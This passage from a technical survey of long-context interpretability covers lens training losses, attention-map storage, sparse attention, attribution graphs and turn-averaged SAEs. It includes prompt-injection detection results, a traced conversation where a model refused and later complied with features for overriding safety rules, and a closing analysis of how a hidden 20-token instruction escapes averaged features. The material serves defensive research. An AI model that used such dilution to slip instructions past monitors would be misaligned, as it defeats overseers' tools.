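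The loss also takes memory, because the KL divergence needs a score for every vocabulary entry at every token. OmniLens offers two ways to reduce this. *Top-k* compares the distributions only on the $k$ entries that the model considers most likely, after rescaling both to add up to 1. That changes the objective, since the lens can put any amount of probability on the remaining entries without penalty. The second version computes the sum exactly for the set $\mathcal H$ of likely entries and estimates the rest from $k'$ random entries $t_i$:

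$$\sum_{v\in\mathcal H}P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}+\frac{1-P(\mathcal H)}{k'}\sum_{i=1}^{k'}\log\frac{P(t_i)}{Q(t_i)} .$$

If the program samples the $t_i$ from outside $\mathcal H$ with probability proportional to $P$, the expected value equals the full divergence. The program still has to normalise $Q$ over the entire vocabulary, which it does one block at a time.

| Loss (GPT-2 Small, rank 64) | Peak memory | Divergence, last layer | Divergence, first four layers |
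|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 16.3 GB | 0.043 | 1.02 |
| Top-k, 512 entries | 4.8 GB | 0.050 | 1.63 |
| 256 exact and 256 sampled entries | 8.2 GB | 0.067 | 1.06 |

Top-k saves the most memory but does badly in early layers, so the sampled version is better for comparing layers throughout a model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the thin matrices matter more than either of these losses. With them, even the full loss fitted on 40 GB GPUs, using 35.5 GB compared with 34.7 GB for the sampled version.

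Training these lenses took around 1,440 GPU-hours. Pettyjohn and colleagues say the largest model with trained lenses before theirs had 20 billion parameters, although they cite concurrent work on models of up to 32 billion. They also ran eight training steps on LLaMA-3.1-405B, which showed that the software runs at that size but did not produce a usable lens.

More accurate lenses do not always give better results in applications. One test used the lenses' predictions at successive layers to detect injected instructions in a prompt. Averaged over ten tasks, the area under the ROC curve for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.893 with OmniLens, 0.898 with full translators and 0.920 with the untrained logit lens. For the 70-billion-parameter model, OmniLens scored higher than the logit lens (0.889 versus 0.862).

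The team also used lenses to look for toxic predictions in six types of component, then subtracted a "toxicity direction" at each. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the outputs of the feed-forward blocks showed the weakest toxic signal, yet changing them reduced toxicity the most. The inputs to the same blocks showed a strong signal, but changing them made the model more toxic. A stronger signal therefore did not indicate a better place to intervene in these blocks. Across all six types, signal and effect had a rank correlation of −0.43, but six points are too few to establish a general rule.

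A lens reading can still help choose the layer at which to intervene. For questions that require an intermediate fact, the team took the difference between states with and without that fact and added it to the residual stream. At high strength, adding it at the layer selected with OmniLens achieved 61% of the best possible gain in the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 34% at the last layer. At normal strength, the last layer was best.

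The lenses for GPT-2 and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models were trained only on sequences of 1,024 tokens. In memory tests with the 8-billion-parameter model, the full loss ran out of memory beyond 2,048 tokens, and both lower-memory losses failed at 8,192. A lens works on one position at a time, so a researcher can apply it at token 900,000, but activations change with position and the translator may be less accurate there. The researcher can check this without labels by comparing the divergence between $P$ and $Q$ at early and late positions in the same documents.

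## Tracing a state back through a long context

A lens applied at token 900,000 may show that the model is about to refuse a request, but not which earlier tokens led to the refusal. To find those tokens, or the features active at them, a researcher has to trace the state back through the context.

Standard transformers move information between tokens only through attention. In each attention head, token $t$ compares its query vector $q_t$ with the key vectors $k_s$ of all tokens up to $t$ and takes a weighted average of their value vectors $v_s$:

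$$w_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t^{\mathsf T}k_s/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t^{\mathsf T}k_r/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{s\le t} w_{ts}\,v_s ,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The $T \times T$ table of these weights is the head's *attention map*. At 128,000 tokens it has 16.4 billion entries and takes 33 GB at 16 bits. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 such maps, or 34 TB. Half of the entries are zero because no token attends to later ones, but 17 TB is still 500 times the size of the residual stream at all 32 layers (34 GB). At a million tokens, the full maps would take 2 PB.

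Information can also travel in several steps through intermediate tokens. If we count one head per layer, a 128,000-token context has 128,000 routes from the first token to the last through two layers, and 8.2 billion through three.

### Attention weights and influence

Even a complete set of attention maps would not establish influence, because heads send much of their attention to attention sinks regardless of content. Qiu and colleagues, cited by Rizwan and colleagues, found that a 15-billion-parameter model put 46.7% of its attention on the first token on average across all layers, and 83% in one layer.

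An attention weight also doesn't measure the length of the value vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.01 contributes less to the output than a weight of 0.02 on one of length 1. Later layers may not use the head's output, or may cancel it. By layer 20, the state at the word "Paris" contains information from many earlier tokens, so a head that attends to that position may be using information from those tokens rather than from the word itself.

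*Activation patching* tests a component's effect directly by intervening on it. A researcher runs the model on two similar prompts that lead to different answers, copies the component's activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Each component needs a separate run, so testing every link between two tokens in a long context is not feasible. Methods that need less computation are useful mainly for deciding which links to test.

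### Summaries instead of full maps

Storing the maps is much harder than computing them. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second takes about five seconds to multiply all queries by all keys at 128,000 tokens for 1,024 heads of width 128. A program can therefore compute the weights one block at a time, update a few summaries and discard each block.

The *entropy* of a token's attention, which is low when a few positions receive most of the weight, is one such summary. With scores $a_s = q_t^{\mathsf T}k_s/\sqrt{d_k}$ and $Z = \sum_s e^{a_s}$, it equals

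$$-\sum_s w_{ts}\ln w_{ts} = \ln Z - \frac1Z\sum_s a_s e^{a_s}.$$

The program keeps both sums as running totals and rescales them to avoid overflow whenever a larger score appears. It can also store the 16 strongest links of every token, which takes 12.6 GB for all heads.

Averages over long contexts need a reference value. Rizwan and colleagues found that the first token's share of attention in a small softmax model fell from 32% at 96 tokens to 13% at 768. Each token's share under an even split would fall faster, so the first token's share rose from 30 to 97 times an even share.

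In some recent models, most layers have no attention map. Rizwan and colleagues count 93 layers in Kimi K3, of which 69 are linear layers that carry a fixed-size state along the text. Only the other 24 compute a distribution over positions.

### Searching for the strongest links

A hierarchical search also avoids most of the comparisons. In *Stream*, Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) developed such a method for interpretability. It repeatedly narrows the candidates, much like a binary search, and keeps only the top $k$ blocks of keys for each query. Its running time grows as $T\log T$ and its memory use grows linearly with $T$.

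Suppose a search divides 128,000 tokens into 16 blocks of 8,000. It splits each block in half, scores the 32 halves, keeps the best 16 and repeats. It reaches single tokens after 13 rounds. For the last token, this takes about 430 comparisons instead of 128,000.

The result depends on how the search scores a block. If it uses the average key, it can miss a single strong link. One key with a score of 10 among 127,999 keys with a score of 0 would receive 15% of the attention, but the average score of its block would be only 0.001. Using an upper bound on the scores in each block is safer.

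Methods for speeding up models provide indirect evidence that most attention links are dispensable. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) limited Qwen3.5-4B to an attention budget of one-sixteenth of the context length. On RULER, a benchmark that mostly tests retrieval of facts hidden in long texts, the model's average accuracy at about 512,000 tokens was 91.2%, compared with 91.5% with full attention.

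Good results on RULER do not prove that the search kept the links the original model relied on. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (2026) argues that most RULER tasks amount to finding and copying, and that larger models may compensate for inaccurate retrieval. Weak links can also matter collectively. *Stem*, another method for faster processing, preserves early parts of the input more carefully because they often influence many later computations. A search that considers each query separately could drop an early token for every query, even though its small effects add up.

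### Retraining a model to attend sparsely

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead of the analysis. They gave every link between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed, and open with probability $\sigma(q_t^{\mathsf T}k_s)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A closed gate sets the weight to exactly zero. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss to a limit $\tau$:

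$$\min \sum_{\text{layers}}\sum_{t,s}\sigma(q_t^{\mathsf T}k_s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss}\le\tau .$$

The pressure towards sparsity increases automatically when the loss is below the limit and eases when it is above.

OLMo-7B kept 0.44% of its links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. GPT-2 kept 0.22%, an average of less than one link per token. Keeping the top $k$ links for every token could not have produced this pattern, even with $k = 1$. On a letter-copying task, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the originals'.

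These experiments used sequences of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. A preliminary test with a one-billion-parameter Llama model extended the method to 8,192 tokens. With about 0.4% of links active, the sparse model found a hidden sentence 91.9% of the time and a hidden passkey 92.2% of the time, compared with 91.8% and 92.5% for the dense model. The test measured retrieval accuracy but did not analyse the circuits behind it. Draye and colleagues call interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge. Keeping 0.4% of the links at 128,000 tokens would still leave 33 million per head.

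The retrained model also works differently from the original. The most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by 40–50%, and individual links by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads matched at random. Draye and colleagues expect this, since they want simpler circuits and aren't trying to preserve the old ones. But a researcher who has to explain what a deployed model did can only use the sparse copy to form hypotheses to test on the original.

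### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph*, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, traces features instead of attention weights. A node can represent a feature active at one token in one layer, an input token, or a possible output token. Error nodes represent the part of each activation that the features don't reconstruct. Each edge is an estimate of how much one node contributed to another.

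To calculate the edges, the program holds attention weights, normalisation factors and other nonlinear steps at their values for this input. What remains is linear. If source feature $A$ has activation $z_A$ and decoder direction $f_A$, and target feature $B$ has encoder direction $g_B$, the estimated effect is

$$W_{A\to B} = z_A\; g_B^{\mathsf T} J f_A ,$$

where the matrix $J$ gives the change in the target's state per unit of change in the source's. If $A$ has an activation of 3 and each unit along its direction raises $B$'s input by 0.2, the edge weight is 0.6. The estimate adds up all linear routes between the two nodes.

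Because the calculation holds the attention weights fixed, an edge doesn't explain why attention connected those tokens. In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" contribute directly to the prediction "small". Draye and colleagues found that five heads carried 80% of this effect in their sparse GPT-2, compared with more than 40 in the original. They then traced what had shaped the queries and keys of those heads, and found that features for "opposite" and "large" mainly drove the keys.

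The graph for that short sentence had 459 features before pruning and 82 afterwards. A graph for $T$ tokens and $L$ layers has up to $T \times L \times K$ feature nodes, where $K$ is the number of active features per token in each layer. With 128,000 tokens, 32 layers and 64 features, that is 262 million nodes and about 17 quadrillion possible edges. The number of nodes grows linearly with the number of tokens and layers, and the number of edges grows with the square of each.

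One remedy is to group output tokens. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* attributes a whole span of output to earlier tokens in one pass, then traces importance back through the model's intermediate reasoning to the input. On retrieval and multi-step reasoning tasks, the method was over 130 times as fast as existing ones, and a single step of tracing back through the reasoning made the attributions substantially more faithful.

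### One set of features per conversation turn

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the residual stream over all tokens of one turn (a single message from the user or the assistant) and train an ordinary SAE to reconstruct that average. Details that change from word to word tend to cancel out, while topic and style remain.

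They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which has a width of 3,584, and a public collection of a million conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 features and kept 128 per sample on average. The SAEs at layer 19, about 70% of the way through the model, were trained on 1.58 million assistant turns, compared with 266 million tokens for an ordinary SAE. At 16 bits per value, the turn averages take up 11 GB and the token activations 1.9 TB. Turns are also closer to independent samples than tokens are, although turns in the same conversation share a topic.

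Massive activations can also distort the mean over a turn. The average turn in this dataset has 168 tokens. In a turn of that length, a single activation with a norm 1,000 times that of the others would contribute about six times as much to the mean as all the rest combined.

Der and colleagues also tried two hybrids. The *decoupled* version trains one SAE on turn averages and a second on each token's difference from its turn average. It is flawed for tracing causes because the second SAE's features can't change when a turn-level feature is removed. The removal shifts every token in the turn equally, which leaves the differences from the average unchanged.

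The *nested* version is a single SAE whose first $h$ features also have to reconstruct the turn average $\bar x$ by themselves:

$$\mathcal L = \sum_t\lVert x_t-\hat x_t\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \bar x-\hat{\bar x}_{1:h}\rVert^2 .$$

They set $\alpha$ to 1. The table gives each version's squared error divided by the average squared length of the activations.

| SAE | Turn-level / token-level features | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
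|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 32,768 / none | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | none / 32,768 | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 16,384 / 16,384 | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Nested | 8,192 / 24,576 | 0.120 | 0.169 |
| Decoupled | 16,384 / 16,384 | 0.128 | 0.212 |

An error above 1 is worse than predicting zero, so the turn-averaged SAE is useless for single tokens. The nested version is nearly as accurate as each specialised SAE on its own task. These errors can't be compared with the unexplained variance in earlier sections, because their denominator includes the mean activation, so an SAE can lower its error just by reproducing that mean.

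### Broad descriptions and specific ones

To compare the features, the team generated a short description of each and gave the descriptions to a language model judge. In one test, the judge had to find the right text among ten. In another, it decided which of two feature lists described a text more completely.

| Features | Right text found | Completeness comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token, maximum over the turn | 95.0% | 67.0% |
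| Per-token, sum over the turn | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Nested, sum over the turn | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Nested, maximum over the turn | 57.3% | 3.4% |

Turn-averaged features give a fuller description of a text, but per-token features preserve the details that identify it. The result for completeness depends on how the judge is run. Across four ways of running it, the turn-averaged SAE's win rate ranged from 49%, which is chance, to 83%. A numerical comparison of the descriptions, made without a judge, also ranked turn-averaged features first, but by a small margin (0.663 to 0.658 for the nested version).

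Der and colleagues treated whole documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens as single turns, roughly 150 times the average training length. They present two examples, chosen from about 50. The turn-averaged SAE found macroeconomics in a financial document, and computer graphics and AI research in a computer science paper. The per-token SAE missed all three topics. The computer science paper is about rendering grass, but none of the listed features is about grass. The turn-averaged SAE gave sensible descriptions of both documents, but two selected examples can't show how reliably it does so at this length.

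### Turn-level graphs and their checks

Averaging over each turn gives the graph one set of nodes per turn instead of one per token. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, this reduces the number of candidate nodes over four layers from 128,000 to about 5,000. Each edge weight is the source feature's activation times its average effect over the tokens of its turn, so long turns don't automatically get larger weights.

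Der and colleagues tested whether these graphs identify the relevant part of a prompt. They wrote a system prompt of 12 paragraphs with different instructions, and eight questions, each about one of the paragraphs. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution was always higher than with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. When the user asked for a sonnet, the poetry paragraph's share rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, still well below the average share of 8.3%. Without this comparison, a researcher would have overlooked that paragraph. Per-token and nested features gave almost the same shifts.

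A second example was a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused a request, later complied and finally produced repetitive text. Automatic pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. The team then selected a path by hand that led from features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers, through one for attempts to override safety rules, to one for repetitive output. With per-token features, the path back from the repetition led to chemical names and JSON. Because this was a single conversation and a hand-picked path, there may be other plausible explanations.

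The intervention checks were more systematic. For each of 300 conversations, the team took the 40 strongest edges between layers, added a unit vector along the source feature's direction at every token of that feature's turn, and measured the change in the target feature. This made 36,000 interventions across the three kinds of SAE. The target feature changed in the right direction nearly every time, and in at least 95% of cases in every graph. The size of the change correlated with the edge weight, but the correlation was weakest for turn-averaged features and declined as conversations got longer.

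The longest of these conversations had six turns, so the checks don't cover documents of 30,000 tokens. The checks also change all the tokens in a turn together, so they can confirm that a turn mattered but not which sentence in it did. The nested SAE scored highest and the turn-averaged SAE lowest on two measures of how fully the features account for the model's computation.

### A brief passage that decides the answer

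An average loses word order, and it also loses whether a feature was weakly active throughout or strongly active in a single sentence. It gives every token the same weight, although Der and colleagues cite evidence that models concentrate information at certain positions, such as the period that ends a sentence.

Suppose an attacker hides a 20-token instruction in a document, and the instruction raises the activation by 15 along some feature's direction at each of those tokens. The mean along that direction rises by 1.8 in a turn of 168 tokens, but by only 0.01 in a document of 30,000 tokens. This is the same dilution that affects mean probes, and the feature would probably not be among the 128 that the SAE keeps. The reconstruction error would not reveal the omission, because the instruction hardly changes the mean. If the model follows the instruction, the features of its reply may reflect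 this, but the graph would trace the effect to the document's general topics.

Shorter spans reduce the problem. If the researcher divides the document into 60 spans of 500 tokens, the mean of the span that contains the instruction rises by 0.6. Keeping the maximum of each per-token feature also helps, as it does with probe scores.

A researcher can also delete each span in turn and run the model again. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 60 runs take about two minutes, and the test needs no features. The test misses an instruction that occurs in two spans, because deleting either copy leaves the other in place. Deleting text also moves everything after it to earlier positions, so replacing the span with neutral text of the same length is a useful second check.
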